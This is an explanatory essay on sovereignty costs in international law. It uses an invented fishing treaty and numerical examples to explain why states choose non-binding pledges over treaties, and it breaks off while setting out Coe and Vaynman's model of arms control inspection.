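# Sovereignty costs as a reason states avoid binding international agreements

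## What sovereignty costs are and how a treaty imposes them

A sovereignty cost is the control over its own decisions that a state loses, or believes it loses, by accepting an international commitment. A government that joins a trade agreement gives up some freedom to set tariffs. One that joins an arms control treaty gives up some choice of weapons and may have to let foreign inspectors into its military plants. Scholars of law and international relations use the idea to explain why states often write detailed promises to one another but decline to make them legally binding. They rely on it most for military matters and new technology, and it now comes up in the debate over binding limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

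### Treaties and pledges

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the ground rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the agreement is called. A treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). A party also may not use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform, a rule that matters at least as much for sovereignty. A parliament can normally repeal its own statutes whenever it likes, but if it passes a law that contradicts a treaty, the state is in breach of the treaty, even though the law may well take effect at home.

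A non-binding instrument is a declaration, code or pledge that states support politically but that creates no legal obligation. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that works to clarify international law, is trying to define the category. In 2026 its drafting committee settled on a written agreement that does not "as such" create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law, the committee's chair, Rolf Einar Fife (2026), reported in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants jointly intended, whatever its label. The International Court of Justice, for example, treated a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya as a treaty. The committee considers a clause disclaiming legal force "normally sufficient" but not conclusive, since other provisions in the same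 text might contradict it.

When an agreement doesn't state whether it is binding, its status is harder to determine. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) described binding force as the default for significant agreements between states unless the parties indicate otherwise, but some members of the Commission's committee would draw no inference from a missing disclaimer. Governments that want only a pledge therefore have good reason to say so in the text. The states behind the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 accord on European security, specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. In 1992 governments put the words "Non-Legally Binding" into the title of their principles on forests.

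When a state breaks a treaty, an injured state can make a legal claim, demand reparation, and in some circumstances retaliate in proportion, for instance by withdrawing trade concessions of equal value. Under a pledge, it can complain and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet shown how much this difference changes behaviour where no strong third party upholds the rule, but they took states' careful wording of their agreements as a sign that states believe it matters. A pledge can still have legal consequences, because over the years it can shape what states do and expect of one another until a customary rule or a more binding agreement emerges.

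States usually join a treaty in stages. Signature can bind a state at once if the treaty provides for it, but large treaties generally also require ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty as binding. Governments often need their legislature's approval before ratifying; in the United States, the Senate must consent. Between signing and ratifying, a state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join.

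Reservations and withdrawal also let a state limit what it has taken on. A state that makes a reservation joins the treaty but excludes or alters the effect of some provision on itself. The treaty may forbid reservations, and no state may make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation also releases the other party from the same provision, to the same extent, in its dealings with the reserving state. Withdrawal ends the commitment altogether. The Vienna Convention permits it only under the treaty's own terms or the Convention's rules, and a state must normally withdraw from the whole treaty rather than from a single article. Most arms control agreements contain a clause, copied from the 1963 test ban treaty, that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests".

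### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues proposed three scales that show how much control a state gives up more precisely than the labels "binding" and "non-binding" do. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds a state. Precision is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes over it and sometimes add to it. Hard law is high on all three scales, or at least on obligation and delegation, while soft law is weaker on one or more.

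States combine obligation, precision and delegation in many ways. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer binds its parties, but mostly in language too general to hold them to. Agenda 21, the environmental programme that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is long and detailed but has no legal force. Abbott and colleagues observed that states often choose arrangements like the last two when concern for sovereign autonomy is strong, and later theorists developed this observation into an argument about costs and benefits.

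A government worried about control may want vague wording in one treaty and very precise wording in another, depending on who interprets the text. Vague wording normally protects a government because states usually interpret the rules that govern them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, obliges its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, and each party has broad discretion over what that involves. If a court interprets the treaty, however, vague wording gives power to the judges, who must decide what the words mean. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, US delegates therefore pressed for clear and specific definitions of each crime to keep the court's authority narrow. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a later article, makes the general point that high precision can mean low delegation.

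Delegation also varies in degree. Mediators can only propose settlements, while arbitrators may or may not have the power to issue binding decisions. Delegation goes furthest with courts that private citizens can approach directly, such as the European Court of Human Rights.

### Which sovereignty a treaty touches

People who say that a treaty threatens sovereignty can mean different things. In *Sovereignty* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four meanings of the term. Domestic sovereignty is how a state organizes authority within its borders and how effectively it exercises control there. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control the movement of goods, people, money and pollution across those borders. International legal sovereignty is a state's standing as an independent entity that other states recognize. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace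 of 1648, is the exclusion of outside actors from a state's own structures of authority. Krasner also argued that states have never been as sovereign as some suppose, which is a reason not to measure a treaty's cost against complete independence.

A treaty leaves international legal sovereignty untouched, since the capacity to make treaties is part of that sovereignty. It may even increase interdependence sovereignty, because two neighbours who agree on river pollution can control something that neither could control alone. Domestic sovereignty changes only if the treaty rearranges authority at home, for example by letting citizens take their own government before a foreign court. Westphalian sovereignty is the most exposed, and the exposure depends largely on delegation, because an inspectorate or a court gives outsiders a role inside the state, while a promise to limit one's own conduct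 does not.

In *The Sovereignty Wars* (Brookings), Stewart Patrick distinguishes a state's authority (its exclusive and legitimate right to make rules), its autonomy (its ability to make and carry out decisions independently) and its influence (its effective capacity to advance its interests). He argues that treaties typically trade autonomy for influence and seldom reduce authority. By joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States gave up an entire class of weapons and gained a say in keeping them from others that it could not have had by acting alone. By joining the International Atomic Energy Agency, it accepted certain nuclear standards and the decisions of the agency's board of governors, which Patrick also counts as a loss of autonomy. On his own definitions, though, a board whose decisions a government must follow looks like a small transfer of authority, and much of the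 political quarrel is over the line between autonomy and authority.

In March 1919 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge debated the draft covenant of the League of Nations with A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard. Lodge feared that the pledge to defend other members would commit American troops in advance and that foreigners would gain a voice in immigration and tariffs. He also objected that the draft had no provision for withdrawal. Lowell answered that practically every treaty limits some power that Congress could otherwise use, and that the League's council could oblige a member to act only if the whole council agreed, including the American representative. Lodge's objections were partly about autonomy and partly about authority, and Lowell's reply was strongest on authority. He did not deny that the United States would lose some autonomy, but he thought the League justified the loss. The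 Senate rejected the treaty containing the covenant a year after the debate.

Only a sovereign state can make a treaty, so accepting a limit is itself a use of sovereignty. Patrick calls accepting such a limit an exercise of sovereignty, not an abdication of it, and adds that the United States can always leave. The legal scholar John Jackson (2003), in *Sovereignty-Modern*, traced the same idea to an argument at the foundations of international law, that no rule binds a state without its consent because no power stands above it.

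A treaty can rest on a state's consent and still reduce its control, because a government consents when it ratifies, while the loss of control falls later, on that government and on successors that may have opposed the treaty. Consent can also weaken. Jackson pointed to treaty institutions whose practice evolves and which then claim to bind members that opposed the change. Patrick is right that no one can physically stop a powerful state from leaving a treaty, but whether it may leave lawfully depends on the exit rules it accepted.

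### One fishing limit, written three ways

Norland, an invented coastal state, shares a cod stock with two neighbours. Its boats land 100,000 tonnes of cod a year and catch another 6,000 tonnes by accident in nets set for haddock. The stock is shrinking, and the three governments agree that Norland should limit its catch to 80,000 tonnes.

Suppose first that Norland and its neighbours put their lower catch limits in a joint declaration that disclaims legal force. Norland's government still has sole legal authority over its own limit. If an election is coming and people in the ports are angry, the fisheries minister can restore the old limit in an afternoon. The neighbours may be furious and raise their own catches in response, which is a reason to hesitate, but they have no legal claim.

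Now the same sentence goes into a treaty that allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice. Norland can no longer raise the limit on its own. It has to persuade its neighbours to amend the treaty, or give notice and wait out the year. Passing a new domestic law would not excuse a breach. Norland still decides which boats get the quota, how to police them, and how to interpret the treaty. Its lawyers conclude that "catch" means cod that the crews set out to catch, so the 6,000 tonnes caught by accident do not count. The neighbours disagree and may call it a breach, but no one has the authority to rule against Norland.

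The third version adds a court that can issue binding rulings and foreign inspectors who may board Norland's boats and examine landing records in its harbours. Norland can no longer decide alone who enters its ports to check on it, or whether its own figures are accepted. The court also has the final say on what the treaty means. If it rules that accidental catch counts towards the limit, Norland must cut a further 6,000 tonnes, which its parliament may not have realised it was voting for. If the treaty had said "sustainable levels" instead of 80,000 tonnes, the court would have had to decide the number too.

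Governments can go further still by pooling, or deciding jointly by a vote that any of them can lose. If a commission of the three states reset the limit each year by majority vote, the other two could outvote Norland on the size of its own catch.

These losses are separate from the cost of compliance. If cod sells for 2,000 euros a tonne, cutting the catch from 100,000 to 80,000 tonnes costs Norland's fleet 40 million euros a year in sales, and some boats will lie idle. Norland bears that cost under the treaty and would bear the same cost under the pledge if it kept it. The compliance cost depends on what Norland promises, while the sovereignty cost depends on who may change, interpret and check the promise.

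Financial costs and loss of control can occur separately. A treaty limit of 120,000 tonnes would cost the fleet nothing today, but Norland would have given up its freedom to expand. If Norland imposed a cut on itself, it would bear the full cost of 40 million euros but keep its control. The two can also increase each other. For example, delegation led to the court's ruling on accidental catch, which adds 12 million euros to the annual bill.

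This makes it harder in practice to explain why states refuse treaties. If Norland rejects the treaty and also ignores the pledge, it may simply want the fish. If it keeps the pledge for ten years, paying its 40 million each time, and still will not sign a treaty with the same number in it, it must be objecting to something besides what it pays now. Even then the two costs are not wholly separate, because the government is partly protecting its freedom to stop paying if compliance becomes more expensive.

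## The theory: why states trade autonomy against binding force

Norland's government would have no reason to let foreign inspectors into its harbours unless it got something in return. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, set out what states gain from binding law, what they give up for it and how they adjust the terms. They used the three scales of obligation, precision and delegation from *The Concept of Legalization*, which both had also worked on. They assume that governments choose the form of an agreement to solve a particular problem, so a pledge can be the best available solution rather than a failed treaty. Oona Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, traced the phrase "sovereignty costs" to a 1994 article by Robert Pahre that discussed the Marshall Plan.

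### What a state gains from hard law

The main gain from binding force is credibility. Norland's neighbours will leave cod in the sea only if they expect Norland to do the same, and they are more likely to expect it if breaking the promise would hurt Norland. A treaty gives them a legal claim, and if there is a court, Norland can't excuse itself with a convenient reading of the text. A breach also makes other governments doubt Norland's word on its other treaties. States sometimes try to contain that damage by presenting the broken agreement as a special case. Abbott and Snidal cite the nineteenth-century United States, which frequently violated its treaties with Indian tribes and tried to distinguish them from its agreements with European countries. They infer from this effort that the damage would otherwise have spread to those other agreements.

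Hard law also reduces bargaining after an agreement is signed, because parties that share a binding text and a procedure for interpreting it don't have to negotiate every dispute afresh. They argue about what the text means instead of relying on threats, which tends to help the weaker side. No treaty foresees everything, but a court or agency can fill gaps as they appear so that no party can exploit them.

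However, hard law takes more work to negotiate, because lawyers and legislators go over every word of a binding text. Abbott and Snidal count these contracting costs separately from the loss of control, and a government in a hurry may choose a nonbinding pledge just to avoid them.

### Three grades of cost

Abbott and Snidal (pp. 436–37) distinguish three grades of sovereignty cost. The lightest is a worse outcome on a particular issue, as when Norland lands less cod than it would like. A heavier cost is the loss of authority over decisions in a whole field. A trade agreement that lets an outside body judge industrial subsidies, for example, constrains every later government that wants to help an industry, including those with plans nobody foresaw when the state joined. The heaviest costs are "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty", which arise when an agreement interferes with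 a state's relations with its own citizens or territory, for example by creating a court that hears citizens' complaints against their own government.

Abbott and Snidal use the term "sovereignty costs" for all three grades and take no position on what sovereignty really is. They rely only on the observation that states often perceive binding law as an infringement. Sovereignty costs therefore depend partly on belief. Two governments can weigh the same inspection clause quite differently, and either may be mistaken about what the inspectors will do.

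### Why delegation is hard to price

Norland can estimate in advance what it will lose under a limit of 80,000 tonnes. It can't do the same for a court, because it doesn't know which disputes will come up or how the judges will decide them. Abbott and Snidal therefore regard delegation as the greatest source of unanticipated sovereignty costs. They draw on the political economist Charles Lindblom's point that authority, once granted, always becomes uncontrollable to some degree.

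The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, shows how much autonomy states can lose under a binding agreement. In 1963 its court ruled that a Dutch transport company could rely directly on the Community's founding treaty in a Dutch court, although three of the six member governments had argued against it. A year later the court ruled that Community law prevails over conflicting national law. The 1957 treaty stated neither rule. The governments could have reversed either ruling only by amending the treaty, which required all six to agree.

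How much autonomy a state gives up to an international court depends a good deal on who may bring cases. In an article included in Simmons and Steinberg's reader *International Law and International Relations* (2006), Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that a court open to individuals and private organizations is likely to receive far more cases than one to which states control access, and that these cases lead more readily to challenges to government actions. A government estimating how much a court will constrain it should therefore examine the access rules as closely as the judges' formal powers.

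Martin Shapiro, a scholar of courts, took the extreme view that growth of this kind is inevitable in any legal system. Abbott and Snidal disagree. They think the advantages of legalization push states strongly toward it but sovereignty costs create significant resistance, so states end up with a mixture of hard and soft arrangements that varies with the issue and the states involved.

### How softer terms lower the cost

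Governments can lower sovereignty costs on any of the three scales. To reduce obligation, they can make a pledge instead of a treaty, or keep the treaty and add an escape clause, a reservation or a short notice period for withdrawal.

States can word an agreement loosely, which protects them as long as no court interprets the text and helps when they don't know how a problem will develop. Abbott and Snidal suggest that a state that dislikes unknown risks may prefer an incomplete agreement even if a complete one took no time or money to negotiate. States can also write a precise rule and set a date for renegotiating it.

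States can delegate less authority by replacing a court with a weaker body. Abbott and Snidal mention institutions that gather information or monitor compliance, and still weaker consultative bodies that only help member states bargain. A state that would never accept a court may accept a monitoring body, and much of the bargaining over a treaty is about the options between the two.

Each of these changes reduces the gain. If Norland can leave on a month's notice, its neighbours will rely on it less. If "sustainable levels" replaces the tonnage, they can't easily tell whether Norland has cheated.

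Softening an agreement also doesn't eliminate its sovereignty costs. Soviet leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 partly to gain recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and the human rights passages they accepted in exchange had no legal force. Dissidents in Moscow and elsewhere in the Soviet bloc soon formed groups to hold their governments to those passages. Abbott and Snidal note that American negotiators had also underestimated the document's long-term significance.

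### Choosing by net benefit

A government choosing between a pledge and a treaty compares their benefits minus their costs. In a hypothetical case, a government expects a pledge to bring benefits worth 4 and to cost it 1 in lost control. A treaty with a court would bring benefits worth 9, because the other parties would keep their promises more reliably, but would cost 7 in lost control. The government chooses the pledge because its net benefit is 3, compared with 2 for the treaty, even though the treaty would do more about the problem.

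If the problem becomes twice as serious, every benefit doubles while the costs in control stay the same. The pledge is now worth 8 minus 1, or 7, and the treaty is worth 18 minus 7, or 11. The government therefore signs the treaty, although it values its autonomy as much as before and the court is just as intrusive.

| Option | Benefit | Cost in control | Net benefit | Net benefit if benefits double |
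|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Treaty without a court | 6 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Treaty with a court | 9 | 7 | 2 | 11 |

The choice between any two options depends on how their benefits and costs differ. Moving from the pledge to the treaty with a court adds 5 in benefits and 6 in costs, so it isn't worthwhile. If benefits rose by a little more than a fifth, the added benefit would exceed 6 and the government would prefer the treaty with a court to the pledge. The middle row shows why so many agreements fall between pledges and fully hard law. In the original case, a treaty without a court beats both alternatives because it loses only part of the benefit of the treaty with a court but avoids most of the cost.

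Sovereignty costs alone therefore never predict refusal. A government may sign despite very high sovereignty costs because the benefits are greater, or refuse a treaty that would take away almost none of its control because the treaty would achieve almost nothing. Attributing a refusal to sovereignty costs also requires some account of what the state would have gained by signing.

It also needs to account for what the other states would have gained, since they may compensate the reluctant one. Suppose a neighbour faces the same benefits but loses only 1 in control under either instrument. For the neighbour, the treaty with a court is worth 8 and the pledge 3. Together the two states get 10 from the treaty and 6 from the pledge, so the neighbour can offer the reluctant government a trade concession worth 2 and leave both better off with the treaty. Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle (2008),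 in *The Myth of International Delegation*, allow for transfers of this kind, which can make a change that would hurt one state acceptable to all. When no such deal appears, the reason may be a high sovereignty cost, or it may be that the states have nothing suitable to trade or don't trust each other to deliver it.

What a state gains and loses from a binding agreement also depends on its power. Abbott and Snidal expect weaker states to value hard law more, since it protects them from pressure, and stronger states to resist it, since they can often get what they want without it. They cite research by Doremus on how the United States protected intellectual property abroad. It pursued legalized arrangements for biotechnology patents, where bargaining power was about equal, and relied on bilateral reciprocity for semiconductors, where it was strongest. This fits their expectation, and it also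 means that a powerful state may prefer informal terms because it is confident it can win a bargain, rather than because it is particularly worried about outside authority.

### Consent and the right to leave

Hathaway accepts that delegation can conflict with sovereignty but thinks critics greatly exaggerate the conflict because they ignore consent. She was answering the "New Sovereigntists", a group of American legal scholars who held that international law takes power from domestic lawmakers and gives it to distant, unaccountable bodies. Like Patrick, she replies that a state can leave, so an international body controls it only as long as it consents. She also asks critics to count the benefits, because delegation often lets states do things they could not do separately and so adds to their authority in the long run. She therefore urged American leaders to reconsider their refusal to delegate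 authority over greenhouse gas emissions and the most serious international crimes.

A state that can leave an agreement need never lose more by staying than it would by leaving. If quitting meant a loss of 3, for example, a government would quit rather than put up with a court that imposed a loss of 7. Hathaway's argument is therefore strongest where states lose little by leaving. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran make much the same argument, but only "barring coercion or extreme exit costs". Abbott and Snidal similarly observe that as states become enmeshed in an institution, they can stand to lose steadily more by withdrawing.

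An easy right to leave limits Norland's loss of control, but it also gives its neighbours reason to think the promise may not last. It therefore reduces the benefit of 9 as well as the sovereignty cost of 7. Much of the benefit of binding law comes from making it hard to change one's mind, so Hathaway's argument doesn't show that states can have the full benefit at the low sovereignty cost she describes.

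### How much states have actually delegated

Guzman and Landsidle challenge the same critics on different grounds. They looked for international bodies with real power over states and found very few, the two conspicuous cases being the United Nations Security Council and the European Union. They attribute the European case to the unusual circumstances after the Second World War and note that no other group of states has shared sovereignty in a similar way. The Security Council's powers were about sixty years old when the article appeared and had remained essentially unchanged, which does not suggest a trend. Almost everywhere else, they argue, delegation is narrow in scope, technical in subject or closely controlled.

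They used the broadest available definition of delegation, under which any grant of authority by two or more states to an international body counts, so that nobody could accuse them of leaving out the threatening cases. Taken literally, they observed, this definition would mean that countries delegate to the International Olympic Committee the power to award medals. They then asked case by case whether a delegation would make a state lose any significant control. They conceded that no one can prove a negative, and they relied partly on examples chosen by critics worried about delegation.

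Others see more movement toward delegation. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites Karen Alter on the spread of international courts since 1990 and Julian Ku on the litigants who increasingly ask American courts to enforce international judgments. Both observations are compatible with Guzman and Landsidle's if the new courts have narrow mandates, as many do. But narrow mandates tend to widen, as the European example shows.

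The rarity of delegation seriously weakens the claim that existing treaties have hollowed out American self-government, but it weakens Abbott and Snidal's argument much less. If delegation carries high sovereignty costs, governments will avoid it, limit it to technical matters and surround it with controls, which is the pattern Guzman and Landsidle found. States accepted the existing delegations because they considered the sovereignty costs low enough, so those modest costs are little guide to the costs of a court with power over military programmes.

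### Reasons for soft law that have nothing to do with control

States might prefer pledges even if they cared nothing for autonomy. Private firms usually want their contracts to be enforceable, because enforceable promises are worth more. In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman (2003) asked why states, which have few ways to make promises credible, routinely decline to use the ones they have, such as treaty form, dispute settlement and monitoring. He explained this by the different effects of a breach. A firm that breaks a contract pays damages to the other firm, so apart from legal fees the two together lose nothing. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, which nobody else gains, or suffers retaliation, which hurts both sides. Sanctions between states therefore destroy value, and a more binding agreement brings harsher sanctions.

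Guzman and Timothy Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, call this the loss avoidance theory. As an invented example, suppose an agreement is worth 100 to two states together if both keep it and nothing if one breaks it. They keep a nonbinding pledge 80 per cent of the time, and a breach causes them a joint loss of 10 through ill will. The pledge is then worth 80 minus 2, or 78. They keep a binding treaty 90 per cent of the time, but a breach sets off retaliation that causes a joint loss of 150. The treaty is worth 90 minus 15, or 75, so the states choose the pledge, even though the calculation doesn't count any loss of control. If the treaty raised compliance to 95 per cent, it would be worth 87.5 and they would choose it.

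Guzman points out a gap in his theory. States could avoid the waste of destructive sanctions by agreeing to pay money damages, as firms do. Outside commercial matters they almost never agree to this, and the one exception he knew of was in the European Union. He leaves the reason open, suggesting among other things that paying or accepting damages may be politically difficult. If states refuse because they don't want an outside body to order a government to pay, then sovereignty costs help produce the sanctions that the theory takes as given. Guzman presents his account as a complement to older ones, and it probably works best that way.

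Guzman and Meyer add other reasons for choosing non-binding agreements. When states need a common standard and none would gain by departing from it, any clear text will do, and a non-binding one is easier to write. When they expect a rule to become outdated, a pledge allows a state to break with it openly and draw the others towards a better rule. Meyer's *Soft Law As Delegation* (2008) explains that every party to a treaty can veto an amendment and hold out for concessions. Because the penalty for deviating from a pledge is lower, states with a strong interest in the subject can change the practice alone. Meyer acknowledges that this favours efficiency over the formal equality of states. The state that moves first keeps its freedom to act, which is close to what Abbott and Snidal mean by control, though its partners may also benefit.

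Guzman and Meyer's last explanation describes how delegating to a tribunal can create the sovereignty costs that states worry about. A tribunal's ruling formally binds only the parties to the case, but it leads every other state under the same rule to expect courts and governments to read the rule that way. States that want deeper cooperation can set up a tribunal for this purpose, because its interpretations reach states that would never have agreed to them in a negotiation. These reluctant states then face a sovereignty cost they did not anticipate, although other governments planned it.

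Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that states in conflict over who gains often use soft law to counter hard law they dislike, as in the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. They expect a state to seek harder law when it is sure of its interests and can gather enough support, and to settle for soft law when it can't. So a pledge may mean only that its sponsors lacked the support for a treaty. Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin, also in the Simmons and Steinberg reader, found that more binding and precise trade rules change what domestic interest groups know about an agreement and how they mobilize, which can weaken support for opening markets further. A trade minister might therefore want softer rules to protect the agreement from opponents at home.

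### Governments that want to be bound

In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), Andrew Moravcsik asked why any government would accept sovereignty costs, by which he meant "the surrender of national discretion", to set up a foreign court that hears its own citizens' complaints against it. He argued that some governments fear their successors more than they fear the court. Leaders of a new democracy may worry that an authoritarian party will win power and dismantle the constitution. Binding the country to an outside court makes that harder, and the loss of discretion falls mostly on the people whom the present government wants to restrain.

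Moravcsik tested this on the negotiations that produced the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. He found that governments of new and less secure democracies most strongly supported compulsory, enforceable obligations, while Britain and other long-established democracies resisted them. The resulting text let states join without accepting either the court's jurisdiction or the right of individuals to complain. British ministers had little reason to fear that their successors would overthrow democracy, so the court offered them little benefit in return for the full loss of autonomy.

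His finding can fit into the net-benefit comparison if protection against future governments is counted among the treaty's benefits. But it shows that treating "the state" as a single actor in that comparison is a simplification. The government that signs a treaty and the government that later has to obey it can value the same loss of control in opposite ways, and the first one decides whether to sign. Abbott and Snidal cite a related argument by Enrico Colombatto and Jonathan Macey that agencies sometimes seek international rules to protect their own position at the expense of domestic groups.

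The lock-in argument, as political scientists call it, applies where the danger comes from inside the country and an outside body can help counter it. Governments have also used trade and monetary commitments to keep later governments from undoing reforms. The argument explains much less about agreements meant mainly to restrain a foreign rival, since leaders rarely need international inspectors to protect them from the outcome of the next election. Researchers can test the argument by checking whether unstable democracies join binding human rights agreements more readily than stable ones, as it predicts.

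### Reading the cost off the refusal

In the invented case, the treaty's sovereignty cost was 7, and this was known before the government decided. Nobody can look up such a figure for a real treaty. An analyst who sees a state refuse to sign may conclude that the sovereignty cost was higher than the benefit, and then use that high cost to explain the refusal. This reasoning is circular and would fit any refusal. If the state had signed, the same analyst could say that the cost was low.

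Abbott and Snidal's lightest grade of sovereignty cost is a "simple difference in outcome". Hathaway objects that, by this standard, every agreement that changes behaviour imposes a sovereignty cost, and so does any event that leads to a different result. Guzman and Landsidle call the term ambiguous and themselves use it for "whatever aspects of a delegation one might be concerned with". Under definitions this loose, a government that refuses a fishing treaty because it wants the fish is refusing because of sovereignty costs.

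Hathaway's own solution is to count only reductions in autonomy as sovereignty costs, so she concludes that an agreement without delegation would probably have few or none. This seems too narrow. Norland's treaty had no court, but it still stopped the fisheries minister from restoring the old limit in an afternoon. Distinguishing lost control from the cost of compliance makes it possible to count Norland's loss as a sovereignty cost without counting every disappointment as one.

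Even with a better definition, the analyst needs evidence of sovereignty costs that doesn't come from the decision itself. States sometimes provide it by accepting one part of an agreement and rejecting another. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lets any party to a dispute over the treaty take it to the International Court of Justice. Hathaway notes that large numbers of states ratified the convention but entered reservations against this clause, rejecting it or requiring their express consent to each case. These governments accepted the ban on genocide, so their objection was to delegating authority to the court. Their motive is still uncertain. A government may object to the court's authority on principle, or it may fear the consequences of losing a case, which is closer to Guzman's explanation than to Abbott and Snidal's.

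Guzman and Meyer recount that the Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would not seek ratification of SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons. They add that it promised to keep to the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and that both sides implemented them for several years. Ratification would have made the limits legally binding without changing them, so the burden of observing them can't explain why Reagan would observe but not ratify. By not ratifying, he kept the freedom to stop, which the United States used in 1986. But the administration also thought the treaty was a bad bargain, so it had little reason to spend political effort getting it through the Senate.

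Studying only the treaties that states have joined can make sovereignty costs look low. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply well with many treaties because those treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. If so, a study of existing agreements will miss those with high sovereignty costs, which states never signed. The benefits of binding agreements also tend to rise with their sovereignty costs. Foreign inspection, for example, makes a state's promises easier to trust but reduces its control. Abbott and Snidal expect sovereignty costs to be highest in security, where a broken promise can also do the most harm.

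A fair test therefore needs two agreements with the same commitments but different rules about who may change, interpret or check them. It also needs a measure of lost control chosen before the researchers know which states signed. If states joined treaties with courts and inspectors as readily as otherwise similar treaties without them, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

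## Why security and new technology are said to cost the most

Abbott and Snidal expect sovereignty costs to be high in security, and sceptics often extend this to new technology, where governments know least about what they would be giving up. These sceptics argue that a mistake may be fatal, that inspectors see too much, that the technology also has civilian uses, and that private firms own it. Some of these arguments concern a state's control over its own decisions, but the others concern its safety or wealth, which a government could want to protect even if it had no objection to outside authority.

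### When a mistake is permanent

If a neighbour secretly overfishes, Norland catches less cod for a few years, but it can still respond and the stock will probably recover. If a state keeps a promise not to build a weapon while its rival secretly builds one, it may not get the chance to respond, because the rival can threaten or attack it before any court has heard the complaint.

The same danger makes ordinary treaty terms riskier in security agreements. Under a fishing treaty, a twelve-month notice period means a season or so of smaller catches for Norland, and a court that misreads a clause makes it lose some money. Under a security treaty, a rival may be able to finish a weapon before the notice period ends, and a court that wrongly forbids a military programme could leave a country undefended.

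The danger also depends on the limit the states choose. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a cap of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when the other side has none.

Much of this fear, though, is that the other side will cheat, which gives a state reason to want more inspection and stronger enforcement. The argument supports a claim of high sovereignty costs only where the state fears that the treaty will stop it from defending itself.

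### Secrets near the weapon

An inspector who visits a base to count missiles also sees how the base is laid out and guarded, and what else it holds. Even a written declaration can let a rival infer more than the state meant to reveal. An inspector learns little of this kind in a fishing harbour, so Norland mainly loses control over who comes in. A military inspection takes away the same control and can also make the state easier to attack.

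How much inspectors learn by accident depends on the state as well as the weapon. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country where the press is free and civilian firms own the relevant factories with one where the army owns them and helps keep the government in power. In the second country, an inspection might reveal corruption, a weak economy or dissent among officers.

### Technology with civilian uses

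Almost all military technology has a civilian counterpart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. A treaty that limits only the military version therefore lets states hide military work in civilian programs, while one that limits both restricts the civilian economy.

Coe and Vaynman give an example from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could not agree to limit tanks and other army vehicles. A ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, would have let spies check compliance without inspectors, but no government would have given up lorries and cars for such an agreement.

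New technology adds uncertainty, because a state that accepts a limit early may give up uses that nobody has yet discovered. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), report this argument but do not think it explains enough, because governments can write treaties with flexible terms and have failed to limit some weapons they understood well.

### Privately owned technology

A government can order its own arsenal to admit inspectors, but if a private firm owns the plant, the government usually needs a law that compels the owner to admit them, and it may face claims over searches, confidentiality or lost property. By Abbott and Snidal's grading, this is among the highest kinds of sovereignty cost, because the agreement interferes in the state's relations with its own citizens.

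Firms also have secrets. Inspectors who visit a commercial drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones might learn how its power systems work and pass the design to a competitor at home. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting their armed forces and almost as much about economic power. They note that in the negotiations for the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspection to protect its trade secrets.

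However, private ownership can make inspection easier to accept. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian firms with no part in defence, which they say partly explains the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Private ownership may therefore lower the military cost of a treaty while raising its legal and commercial cost.

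### Coe and Vaynman's model

Arms are expensive, so two rivals who could foresee the outcome of an arms race would both gain by agreeing on that outcome and saving the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat secretly. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove this fear by allowing inspections, so they ask what stops states from allowing enough of them.

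In their model, two states, A and B, repeatedly divide something in dispute. In each period, A either acts against B (for example by war, sanctions or building up its own forces) or offers it a share. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still invest secretly in arms. A successful investment becomes obvious to everyone, and A may detect even a failed one, especially if B is open. But openness can also improve A's prospects in a conflict by showing A where B is weak.

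With no deal, B stays closed and arms, and A may respond with force or arms of its own. A deal saves both sides these costs, and A can pass part of the saving to B as a reward for compliance. B will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

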